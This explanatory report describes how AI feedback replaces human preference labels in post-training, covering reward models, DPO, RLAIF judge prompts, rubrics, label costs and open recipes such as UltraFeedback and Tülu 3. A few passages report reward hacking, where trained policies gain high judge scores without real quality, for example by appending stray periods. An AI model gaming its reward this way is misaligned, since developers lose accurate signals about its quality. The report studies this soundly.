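# Replacing Human Preference Labels with Cheaper AI Feedback

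## How preference labels train a language model and how an AI writes them

A preference label records which of two or more answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of chat assistants collect tens of thousands of these labels for post-training, the training that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text plausibly, but the text is not necessarily helpful. Most requests have no single correct answer that a developer could write for the model to copy, but people can compare two answers and pick the one they prefer.

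People made these judgments at first. Since 2022, developers have increasingly used other language models instead, because a model's label costs far less than a person's and arrives immediately. Model-written labels, scores and critiques are called AI feedback. An AI judge ("LLM-as-a-judge" in much of the literature) is a language model prompted or trained to compare or score answers. How much reliability developers give up by using one depends on what the labels do in training and how the judge arrives at them.

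### From one label to a trained model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) illustrates its task with a Reddit post by a 20-year-old man who has his first ever date the next day. He met the girl at a festival, they are going to cycle to the beach, and he is nervous and wants tips. The task is to summarize the post in fewer than 48 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Two models produced two summaries. Summary A mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, and includes questions about what to bring and do. Summary B mentions that this is his first ever date, that they are cycling there and that he is nervous and excited, and includes a request for tips.

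If a labeler reads all this and picks B, the training record contains the post, the chosen summary and the rejected one. It leaves out the labeler's reasons and usually the strength of the preference. Labelers often mark their choice on a graded scale (early work on Anthropic's Claude used eight points, with no option for a tie), but according to Nathan Lambert in *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, almost everyone reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Lambert also says the reason for collecting comparisons is that judging is far easier than writing. Someone who could not write a good poem about a goldfish can still tell which of two is better.

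Preference labels are used in a pipeline called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. First, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, using a training set of about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then compared the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts. To save time, they ranked four to nine answers at once. Each pair in a ranking supplies a label, so ranking four answers produces six labels and ranking nine produces 36.

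From these pairs the developers fit a reward model, a model that gives any answer a numerical score. They take the language model from the imitation stage, remove the final layer, which outputs probabilities for the next token, and put in a layer that outputs a single number. What ties the scores to the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A))

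The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If the half-trained reward model gives summary B a score of 2.0 and summary A a score of 1.2, the difference is 0.8, and the formula gives B a 69% chance of winning the comparison. With equal scores the chance would be 50%, and with a difference of 3 it would be 95%. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference matters, so adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the probability. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0.

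Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives the recorded choices a high probability. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the labeler's choice. The labeler picked B, so the penalty is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, and the correction slightly widens the gap between the two scores. If the labeler had picked A, the penalty would have been 1.17, and the correction would have pushed the scores in the opposite direction more than twice as strongly. Careless choices therefore do some damage, but over thousands of pairs these errors, called label noise, mostly cancel out. A taste that the labelers share, perhaps for longer summaries, is called label bias, and it does not cancel out however many labels the developer buys.

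The last stage trains the policy, the model that will become the assistant. The policy writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. People don't label anything at this stage. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for it, and only the reward model scored the answers, which the labelers never read.

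That arrangement has an obvious weak point. The reward model learned from answers of a certain kind, and nobody knows what its scores are worth on very different ones. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

reward = score − β × ln(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

With β at 0.05, an answer that the policy has made twenty times as probable as it was at the start loses 0.15 from its score. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing into one stock answer. Without a penalty like this, the policy may drift into reward hacking, gaining high scores without the quality that the score was meant to measure. A possible, harmless example appears in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), where trained policies often ended summaries with stray periods or spaces. The researchers suspected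 reward hacking and used a script to delete the extra characters before human raters saw the text.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shorter route that needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the policy can act as its own reward model. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model, and this score goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. Training on a labeled pair then raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly where the policy's scores put the pair in the wrong order.

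### How a model writes the label

A reward model or DPO can be trained on preference labels written by either a person or a language model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the procedure is the same as with human labels, except that a language model chooses the preferred response. Lambert traces the term to Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI paper. Lee and colleagues at Google described a labeling procedure in enough detail to follow step by step, and human raters liked the resulting policies about as well as policies trained on human labels. They used PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model, as the judge without training it specially for the task.

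The prompt to the judge opens with instructions. The short version is essentially a request to say which summary is better. The long version resembles the guidance that human labelers get and defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality in detail. The prompt may then include worked examples, each with a post, two summaries and the correct answer. It ends with the post and two summaries that need a label, followed by an unfinished line, "Preferred Summary=", for the judge to complete.

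Before it completes that line, the model writes a rationale. The software replaces the unfinished line with a request to discuss the two summaries and explain which is better, lets the model write up to 512 tokens, and then pastes the explanation into the prompt ahead of the unfinished line. The rationale can therefore improve or worsen the verdict. In one rationale that Lee and colleagues reproduce, the model marks a summary down for stating that the writer's girlfriend has graduated from college, when the summary mentions her "lack of college graduation".

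The label itself comes from probabilities. At each step a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and ordinarily the software picks one token and moves on. Lee and colleagues leave out the picking and read off the probabilities of two tokens, "1" and "2". Suppose summary A stands first in the prompt and summary B second, and that the model puts 0.54 on "1" and 0.36 on "2", with the remaining 0.10 scattered over irrelevant tokens. Divide both by their sum, 0.90, and the result is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. (The paper describes this step as a softmax over log-probabilities, which is the same arithmetic.)

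A wins this first pass. But AI judges tend to favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the software repeats the procedure with the order reversed. Suppose that with B first, the model puts 0.72 on "1" and 0.18 on "2", which normalizes to 0.8 for B and 0.2 for A. The average of the two passes is 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A, so B wins. The first summary scored higher both times, but by a larger margin when it was B, so the first pass alone would have picked the wrong winner.

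AI labelers often choose the same position in both orders. On summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model did so 18% of the time, and the smallest 56% of the time. When the choice depends almost entirely on position, averaging the two passes gives each response a label close to 0.5. This is safer than a confident wrong label, but the developer has paid for two passes and learned almost nothing about the pair.

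A label of 0.6 to 0.4 is a soft label, whereas a person's click gives a hard one, 1 to 0. Training a reward model on a hard label always pushes the two scores further apart, because the formula never quite reaches 100%. With this soft label, training instead pulls B's score toward 0.41 above A's, where the formula gives B a 60% chance, so the scores reflect how close the comparison was. DPO in its basic form takes only a chosen and a rejected answer, so a developer who uses it has to round the label to "B wins". Lee and colleagues round AI labels in the same way to compute their agreement rate with human labels, which is the share of comparisons on which both choose the same answer.

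The prompt varied by task. For summaries, the team used the long instructions and a rationale, without worked examples. For helpful dialogue, they kept the rationale but used the short instructions. For harmless dialogue, they dropped the rationale and added two worked examples. That prompt asks the judge to pick the more harmful answer, so the label must be reversed before training. The team chose these versions by testing which prompts produced labels that best matched human ones, so people still influenced the setup even where no person labeled the training data.

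Newer judges often don't use the token probabilities. According to Lambert, the model now more commonly reasons in writing and then states its choice. A well-known example is the prompt from MT-Bench, a test for chat models. Its instructions are to compare two answers without regard to their order or length, explain the comparison briefly, and end with a letter for the winner or for a tie. Any model that can write can do this, but the single letter gives no more information than a person's click on the preferred answer.

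Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Lee and colleagues' procedure makes the claim about AI labels plausible. Their judge wrote its rationales at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, so it should give the same pair in the same order the same verdict every time. If the judge uses a wrong standard for what makes a good summary, it will repeat the error on every pair where that standard is relevant, whereas a tired human labeler makes scattered errors.

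### Where the model takes the person's place

In the methods described so far, the judge labels pairs for a reward model or for DPO before the policy starts to train. Developers can inspect the labels, filter them, mix them with human labels and reuse them. Because the judge isn't needed while the policy trains, it can be a large, slow model. Lee and colleagues labeled with the large version of PaLM 2 and trained reward models from the extra-small one. They describe this as a form of distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a bigger one's outputs. The policy then trains against the smaller reward model.

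An AI judge can also score answers during reinforcement learning, without a reward model. Lee and colleagues named this "direct RLAIF". They wanted to avoid reward models because they become outdated. A reward model trains on answers from the starting policy, and as the policy changes, the policy's answers look less and less like that training data. Developers can periodically collect new labels and train a new reward model, but that is slow. In direct RLAIF, the judge rates each new answer as the policy produces it, on a scale from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect).

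Here too the score comes from token probabilities. Suppose the judge puts 0.1 on "6", 0.3 on "7", 0.4 on "8" and 0.2 on "9". The software multiplies each rating by its probability and adds the products to get an expected score of 7.7. For another answer, the judge might put 0.2 on "7", 0.5 on "8" and 0.3 on "9", for an expected score of 8.1. If the judge gave only its most probable rating, both answers would get an 8 and the policy could not learn from the difference between them. A last step rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, 7.7 becomes 0.49 and 8.1 becomes 0.58.

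With live scoring, the judge has to run on every answer the policy writes, which favors a small judge. Lee and colleagues switched to the extra-small PaLM 2 here to save computing power. The judge also rates each answer alone, so its consistency can't be checked by running it again with two answers in reverse order. And because the policy trains directly against the judge, training can push it toward whatever the judge overrates.

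An AI judge can also evaluate a finished model by comparing its answers with another model's or grading them on a benchmark, which produces a score for people to read. Lambert considers this the most widespread use of AI feedback because far more people evaluate models than train them. A biased judge used this way misleads people choosing between models but doesn't change the models themselves.

Evaluation and training are harder to separate in practice than in theory. To pick the final version of each policy, Lee and colleagues took four promising checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training), used a language model to estimate how often each one beat the starting model, and read about a dozen outputs themselves. The main comparison between human and AI feedback relied on human raters, but the language model's estimates had already helped determine which policies they rated.

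### Rubrics

The long instructions for summaries apply the same four qualities to every post. A rubric goes further: it is a list of written criteria, often specific to one prompt, against which a judge scores an answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each criterion a weight, have a judge decide for each one whether the answer meets it, and compute

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

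Their weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. A rubric for the Reddit post might have four criteria: the summary mentions that this is a first date (essential), asks for advice on what to bring and do (important), mentions the bicycles (optional) and adds nothing that is not in the post (pitfall). Summary B meets all four and scores 1. Summary A leaves out the first date and the bicycles, so it scores 1.6 out of 2.9, or 0.55. This score comes with an explanation that anyone can check against the text, unlike a bare 7 out of 10.

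Other versions score answers differently. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives undesirable properties negative weights, so an answer loses points for having them. *RubricHub* (2026) separates criteria that a simple program can verify, such as word count, from those that require a language model, such as tone. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric at once and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. Developers then don't have to set numerical weights, but they can't see how the judge combined the criteria. Using a checklist still involves judgment. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) stresses that rubrics are ordinary text and that ambiguous wording affects the training.

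Rubrics can be used to score answers during training or to evaluate models. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical advice, uses them to evaluate answers in 5,000 conversations. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation and that GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets them. Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics as a training reward. For most of their experiments, OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, using a reference answer from the dataset as a guide. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, applied the criteria during training and also graded the trained models on HealthBench.

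## What human and AI labels cost

Published prices for one human preference label range from about 17 cents to more than $10, and those for an AI label range from about a tenth of a cent to six cents. AI feedback can therefore appear about 12 times cheaper than human feedback or more than 1,000 times cheaper, depending on which two figures are compared. Most of these figures come from a line or two in an academic paper, and the researchers included different things in their calculations.

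### Six cents against 67 cents

Lee and colleagues published their calculations, so their estimate is the easiest to check. They labeled with Google's PaLM 2 but priced the work at OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 rates of $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. For a pair of Reddit summaries, the prompt averaged 830 tokens and the rationale averaged 61.

reading: 830 × $0.03 / 1,000 = $0.0249

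writing: 61 × $0.06 / 1,000 = $0.0037

both orders: 2 × ($0.0249 + $0.0037) = $0.057

So the published figure of $0.06 counts both orders, but it leaves out a second call to the model. For each order, the team's software calls the model once for the rationale and again for the verdict. The second call takes the prompt and the rationale as input, 891 tokens in all, and adds $0.027 per order. With both calls in both orders, a label costs about $0.11. With newer judges that give the rationale and the verdict in one call, it costs about $0.057.

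The team based the human price on Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words for classification tasks. The midpoint is about $0.11 per unit. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, so one human label costs 304 / 50 × $0.11, or $0.67. This is 12 times the price of an AI label, or six times if the second call is included. The $0.67 pays for one person to read the post and summaries once. It doesn't include the instructions, which a person reads once and remembers, whereas the developer pays for the model to process them on every call.

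### The other price records

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built a simulator for cheap experiments on learning from feedback, using OpenAI models in place of crowdworkers. They paid $6 per 1,000 comparisons, about a tenth of what Lee's team calculated for the same year. Part of the difference is that they put up to five pairs into one GPT-4 call, so they paid for the prompt's worked examples once per call rather than once per pair. They also showed each pair in only one order, chosen at random, and used other OpenAI models alongside GPT-4. They give the human price only as a multiple of the AI price, 50 times in the abstract and 45 times in the introduction, which implies roughly $0.30 per human label.

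Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, paid crowdworkers $18 an hour and got 6,000 annotations for $1,000, or $0.17 each. At that wage, $0.17 pays for 33 seconds, which is a short time to read an instruction and two answers. Two thirds of the annotations were ratings of a single answer, though, so a comparison probably cost more than the average. Four workers judged every item, so each item cost $0.67, which happens to match Lee's figure. For the AI labels, the team chose GPT-3.5-Turbo, partly because it was 20 times cheaper than GPT-4. Comparing 46,500 pairs in both orders cost $600, or 1.3 cents per pair.

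In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) spent about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgments to train a smaller judge, or about four cents per judgment. The cost may be only two cents, because GPT-4 judged every question twice, once with a reference answer and once without, and the $4,000 may cover both. To get judgments with the answers in reverse order, they used software to copy each judgment and swap the answers and scores, which avoided paying for another GPT-4 pass.

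In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese company Tencent collected nine answers to each prompt, giving 36 pairs per prompt. GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled all 36 pairs in both orders for ¥0.32, or about an eighth of a US cent per pair at seven yuan to the dollar. The team put the cost of human labels at ¥6.3 per pair, with three annotators for each pair, and at about ¥150 per prompt. These two figures are inconsistent, since 36 pairs at ¥6.3 each would cost ¥227, and the team does not explain the difference. Either figure may overstate the cost of human labeling, because people can rank all nine answers at once, as the labelers for InstructGPT did.

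Two sources give prices from 2026. In his textbook chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert puts a piece of human preference data at $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and AI feedback at less than $0.01. He uses GPT-4o, now an old model, as his example of an AI judge and cites no price list. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports actual costs, but for a different task, deciding whether TikTok comments are hate speech. GPT-5.2 labeled 25,974 comments for $28, and crowdworkers labeled 5,000 for $416.

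| Source | Year of prices | Task | Human label | AI label | Ratio | What the figures include |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | 2023 | Compare two answers | about $0.30 (implied) | $0.006 | 45–50 | Several OpenAI models; pairs batched; one order |
| Bansal and colleagues | 2023 | Compare two answers (human price also averages in ratings) | $0.17 | $0.013 | 13 | One crowdworker; GPT-3.5-Turbo, both orders |
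| Zhu and colleagues | 2023 | Score two answers and give reasons | none | $0.02–0.04 | none | GPT-4; no second pass in reverse order |
| Lee and colleagues | 2023 | Compare two summaries | $0.67 | $0.057 | 12 | One reader at list price; GPT-4 prices, both orders, one call each |
| Li and colleagues | 2024 | Compare two answers | $0.90 | $0.0013 | about 700 | Three annotators; GPT-3.5-Turbo, both orders |
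| Lambert | 2026 | Preference data in general | $1 to over $10 | under $0.01 | over 100 to over 1,000 | Rough estimate, no breakdown |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | 2026 | Classify a short comment | $0.083 | $0.001 | 77 | Crowdworkers at £9 an hour; GPT-5.2 at the batch rate |

### Why the ratio varies so much

The ratio of 12 from Lee's team and the ratio of about 700 from Tencent differ mainly because of their AI prices, which are about a factor of 45 apart. Their human prices are close, at $0.67 and $0.90. Using GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of GPT-4 accounts for most of the difference in AI prices, if the twentyfold price difference that Bansal's team reported is a fair guide. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used both crowdworkers and models to look for wrong labels in existing datasets. Running one prompt in that project cost about $4.50 with GPT-4, $0.15 with PaLM 2 and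 $0.10 with the open models Mistral and Llama 3.

The ratio can be low even with a cheap judge. Bansal's team also used GPT-3.5-Turbo, but their ratio was only 13 because the calculation prices a human label as half a minute of one crowdworker's time. Counting all four workers who judged the item raises the ratio to 52. Tencent's human price includes three annotators per pair, while Google's includes one reader.

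The TikTok study describes the cost gap between people and GPT-5.2 as roughly tenfold. That is about the ratio of the total bills, which were $416 for people and $34 for GPT-5.2, including a $6 filtering step. But GPT-5.2 labeled five times as many comments, and each human label cost about 77 times as much.

### A bill for 100,000 pairs

At the 2023 prices that Lee and colleagues used, human labels for 100,000 pairs cost $67,000 and GPT-4 labels cost $5,700, or about $11,000 with the second call. The lowest 2023 figures in the table are $17,000 for human labels, with one crowdworker per pair, and $600 for AI labels.

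At Lambert's 2026 prices, the human labels cost from $100,000 to more than $1 million, and the AI labels cost less than $1,000. The AI labels would cost about $110 at GPT-5.2's price for labeling TikTok comments, but preference pairs cost more to label. Two chatbot answers are much longer than a comment, and a careful developer pays to have each pair labeled in both orders. A few hundred dollars seems a more sensible guess.

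The difference between these bills probably reflects different kinds of human work rather than a steep rise in the price of the same work. Lambert thinks the cost of human labor stays roughly constant while models get cheaper. The 2023 papers probably priced crowdwork, whereas he seems to mean the curated data that developers buy from specialized companies. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) complain in *Dr. SoW* that such data is prohibitively expensive and its collection opaque, which may be why the published records contain so little about it.

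Once AI labels are this cheap, making them even cheaper saves little more. If human labels cost $100,000, an AI judge that is 100 times cheaper saves $99,000, and one that is 1,000 times cheaper saves $99,900. Whether an AI label is as informative as a human one matters far more to a developer than the next cut in token prices.

### Costs that the price per label leaves out

Lee's team lists three costs that its estimate omits, none of them small: training annotators, paying experts instead of crowdworkers, and setting up the AI labeling.

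Recruiting and checking people can double the price of a label. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) paid crowdworkers £15 an hour to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant a group, a specific person or nobody in particular. Each worker labeled 48 comments in about an hour, which comes to £0.31 ($0.41) per label. But of 41 crowdworkers who said they had expertise in English, only 18 passed Hartmann's accuracy check, which was possible because the comments had known answers. If the cost of all 41 workers is divided among the labels from those 18, each label costs £0.71 ($0.93). Preference labels have no answer key, so buyers pay several people to judge the same pair and look at where they disagree.

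Someone also has to review the workers' submissions. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, 1,200 crowdworker annotations cost $572, including two pilots, or $0.48 each. That total excludes the researchers' own time over about five rounds of annotation and review, in which they found explanations that contradicted the label and explanations pasted from the source text.

Expert pay probably explains why the top of Lambert's range is higher than the rest of the table. A specialist who earns $100 an hour and needs six minutes to check two technical answers costs $10 per pair. The published records contain no itemized bill for this kind of work.

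AI labels also bring human costs, because someone has to check how good the AI judge is. Bansal and colleagues paid $750 for all 71,000 of their AI labels. They paid people $2,000, half for the annotations they compared with the AI's and half for evaluating the finished models. The TikTok study used 1,200 comments only for evaluation. At the study's price for human labels, these cost about $100, more than three times the whole GPT-5.2 bill. Tencent's improved labeling method, which first checks the answers to math and multiple-choice questions against known solutions, adds only ¥0.03 per prompt. But it requires existing solutions, and for private data the team suggests having people write them.

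The delay from human labeling is harder to price. At 33 seconds per label, labeling 100,000 pairs once each takes 926 hours, or nearly two working weeks for the 13 people who did the comparisons for Bansal's team. The smallest JudgeLM model judges 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight A100 graphics processors (GPUs), so it would need an hour for 100,000, or about 17 hours if it also writes out its reasons. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is $16 without reasons and about $270 with them. The wait for human labels matters most to developers who change the policy often and want fresh labels each time. Li and colleagues give this as a main reason for using AI feedback.

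### License terms

A developer who pays for a proprietary model's verdicts may not be free to use them. According to Xu and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, using a proprietary model as the judge brings license restrictions that generally prevent commercial use. They mention this in passing and quote no contract, and they had a reason to stress it because their paper offers a way around proprietary judges. Whether a clause restricts the use of bare preference labels, or only of text that the new model learns to imitate, depends on its wording. Training a private judge on GPT-4's verdicts, as the JudgeLM team did, may not solve the problem, because the private judge is itself a product of GPT-4's output.

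Academic papers can mostly ignore these terms. A company that wants to sell its model can't, and for such a company the cheapest price in the table may simply not be on offer. It can use an open-weight judge instead, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, and check that model's license. The method in *Dr. SoW* needs two open models and no written verdict. One of them, the strong model, has had more training toward human preferences than the other. The score of an answer is

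score = ln(probability under the strong model / probability under the weak model)

and the answer with the higher score becomes the chosen one. This is close to the score that DPO uses, except that the two models need not be the before and after of a single DPO run. The developer pays for running both models over both answers, and the models do not have to generate any text.

### When the judge scores every answer

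All the prices so far are for labels that a developer buys once and stores. If the judge scores answers during reinforcement learning, the developer pays for computing time throughout every run.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the computing used at Meta to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with an AI judge. The policies were trained on four machines with eight A100 GPUs each. Another four machines of the same kind ran only the judge, a model of similar size that reasons in writing before it gives a score. A run of 1,200 steps lasted about 120 hours, so the judge used about 32 × 120 = 3,840 GPU-hours, as much as the policy. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $7,700, several times the 2026 price of 100,000 stored AI labels.

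The judge scored at least 1.2 million answers in a full run (1,200 steps with a batch of 1,024), so each verdict cost at most about 0.6 cents. The same number of human labels at $1 each would cost $1.2 million, and training would have to stop at every step to wait for them. Live judging is affordable only with an AI judge, but it needs so many labels that the total cost is no longer negligible.

Training a judge adds to the cost of AI labels. Liu's team trained its reasoning judges in two stages, which by their figures took roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours per judge, plus the cost of having a larger model write the training examples. Because of the expense, they limited the reasoning judges to 8 billion parameters, while their judges that scored without reasoning had up to 14 billion.

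When a judge reasons at length, writing the reasoning can cost more than reading the prompt. In the estimate by Lee and colleagues, the 61-token rationale made up only 13% of the price, and reading the prompt made up the rest. The 8-billion-parameter judge at Meta wrote 43 tokens of reasoning per verdict at its lowest setting, 200 at the middle one and 982 at the highest. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, writing 982 tokens would cost about six cents, more than twice as much as reading Lee's prompt. Developers can save money by having the judge reason less, but in Liu's experiments the policies trained with judges that reasoned less were more prone to reward hacking.

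Comparing answers in pairs takes even more compute than scoring them one by one. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, which require eight judgments if scored individually. Those answers form 28 pairs, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. On the same hardware, Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long. A run of 1,200 steps would take about a month instead of five days, so they decided against larger experiments with pairwise judges.

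## How open post-training recipes came to use AI labels

Commercial developers rarely publish their preference data, so the switch to AI labels is easiest to follow in open recipes, which are post-training procedures whose developers release the data and steps so that others can repeat them. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports that, as of November 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, had released its post-training data.

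Before AI labels, few open developers had trained on preferences at all, so most had no human labels to replace. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) attributes the lack of preference training to a shortage of data, which it traces to the money, time and knowledge that human labeling takes. The largest human-labeled dataset in its comparison, Anthropic's helpfulness data, had 118,263 pairs. Four others had between 17,000 and 93,000, and some covered a single task such as summarization. GPT-4 labeled all 340,025 pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset, which first came out in 2023.

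### Turning GPT-4's scores into pairs

UltraFeedback collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, it drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca 7B, and had each write an answer. The pool included several sizes of the same model family because, if all the good answers came from one family, a reward model could learn to recognize that family's style instead of quality. To vary the answers further, UltraFeedback gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as being truthful.

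GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the answer expresses uncertainty where it should) and helpfulness. The prompt defined each score and contained all four answers, which was meant to keep the scoring consistent between answers. GPT-4 also had to write a rationale for each score. In a separate call for each answer, it wrote a critique with suggestions and gave an overall score.

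Each answer's score is the average of its ratings on the four aspects. Suppose the four answers to a prompt score 4.5, 4.0, 4.0 and 2.75. They form six pairs, but the pair tied at 4.0 has no winner, so this prompt supplies five labels. If every prompt had supplied six, the total would have been about 384,000. Ties probably explain most of the gap between that and the published count.

Scoring by aspect seems to have helped a little. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the averaged aspect scores and another on the overall scores, and tested both on four sets of human choices. The first model predicted 65.2% of the choices in one set, against 62.0% for the second, and the two were within a point of each other on the rest. The advantage may come from the narrower criteria or from showing GPT-4 all four answers at once, since GPT-4 gave the overall scores without either.

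Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that Hugging Face released in late 2023, was the best-known early model trained on this data. Its developers used DPO to train it on UltraFeedback's answers and scores as they stood, so they didn't have to collect their own preference labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) describes the usual way to get one pair per prompt, which is to take the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one. In the example above, this pairs the 4.5 with a 4.0 two times out of three, and later teams found that models learn little from such close pairs.

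### Newer answers and a choice of judges

Tülu 3 is a family of chat models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Its developers kept the structure of UltraFeedback but replaced most of its components. They used 271,409 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

Lambert and colleagues put much of their effort into choosing prompts. Some were reused from the imitation stage, some came from the same sources but were new to the model, and some were existing prompts with an added constraint, such as a required format. They also tested whether forming more pairs from each prompt could make up for having fewer prompts. Using UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts, they trained once on 64,000 pairs and once on 383,000, and the average results were about the same. Adding useful data therefore requires new prompts, each with its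 own answers and judgments.

The team updated the pool of models that generated the answers, partly because some of the old ones, such as WizardLM, were no longer available. It also added answers from Tülu's own checkpoint after the imitation stage, and 19,444 of the pairs compare one of these with another model's answer. Including these pairs raised the average benchmark score, plausibly because their labels concern mistakes that Tülu itself makes.

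GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 on the same four aspects, and the average scores were turned into preference pairs by the usual rule. Nearly 20,000 of the pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model were made without scores. For each of these, GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to loosen one of its constraints, for example by asking for any number of bullet points instead of three, and the answer to the looser prompt was used as the rejected answer to the original prompt.

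Before settling on GPT-4o, the team had five AI judges label the same 10,000 prompts and answers and trained a model on each set of labels. The trained models' average scores were 57.3 with labels from GPT-4o, 57.2 with Llama 3.1 405B, 57.0 with GPT-4 Turbo, 56.9 with GPT-4o mini and 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B. Differences this small could easily be chance, and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B would have done about as well as GPT-4o. The team chose GPT-4o because it was easy to use, cheaper per request and fast at processing requests in batches.

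The paper doesn't cleanly compare human and AI labels. The closest experiment ran prompts from HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, two human-labeled datasets, through the Tülu 3 pipeline. Models trained on the new versions scored higher than models trained on the originals. But better answers could explain the whole gain, because the pipeline replaced the answers as well as the labels, and UltraFeedback, which already had AI labels, improved in the same way.

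### Pairs that need no judge

In 2025, several open recipes stopped using a judge for some or all of their pairs. They take one answer from a strong model and one from a much weaker model, and treat the strong model's answer as the better one.

The main evidence for this shortcut comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The paper begins with a toy experiment on a small Llama model whose answers contained an average of 5.9 bold section headings. Training the model to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Using DPO to make it prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81, with nearly every word a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1. The model had learned the direction of the difference and gone far beyond either example, so a chosen answer can be worse than what the model already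 writes and still teach it something.

They then applied the idea to Tülu 3. Starting from its 8-billion-parameter checkpoint, they kept the prompts but took every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B, a small Alibaba model, and every rejected answer from the 1.5B version. The checkpoint's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's own data, with answers from much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge, had brought the same checkpoint to 63.0.

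The size rule makes mistakes, since the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. When the team had GPT-4o judge the same pairs, it agreed with the rule on 80.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the result with the size rule, so correcting a fifth of the labels brought no overall benefit. (GPT-4o's choices aren't a gold standard either.)

The same paper proves a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. A model's strength α is the cosine of the angle between its parameters and the perfect ones, so 1 is perfect. Two teachers label the data, and a student learns to prefer the stronger teacher's labels. The useful part of what the student learns is

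signal = (α of stronger teacher − α of weaker teacher) × (1 − (α of student)²)

With teachers at 0.5 and 0.3 and a student at 0.8, the signal is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, which is positive even though both teachers are worse than the student. Training helps if this signal is larger than a second term, which grows when the difference between the teachers points in the same direction as the student's errors. This overlap is usually tiny when there are many parameters and the teachers are unrelated. But language models learn from much the same text, so their errors may overlap more than the proof's conditions allow.

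The gap in quality between the two models has to be large enough. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the gap between the models' average GPT-4o scores grew to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then leveled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the student worse.

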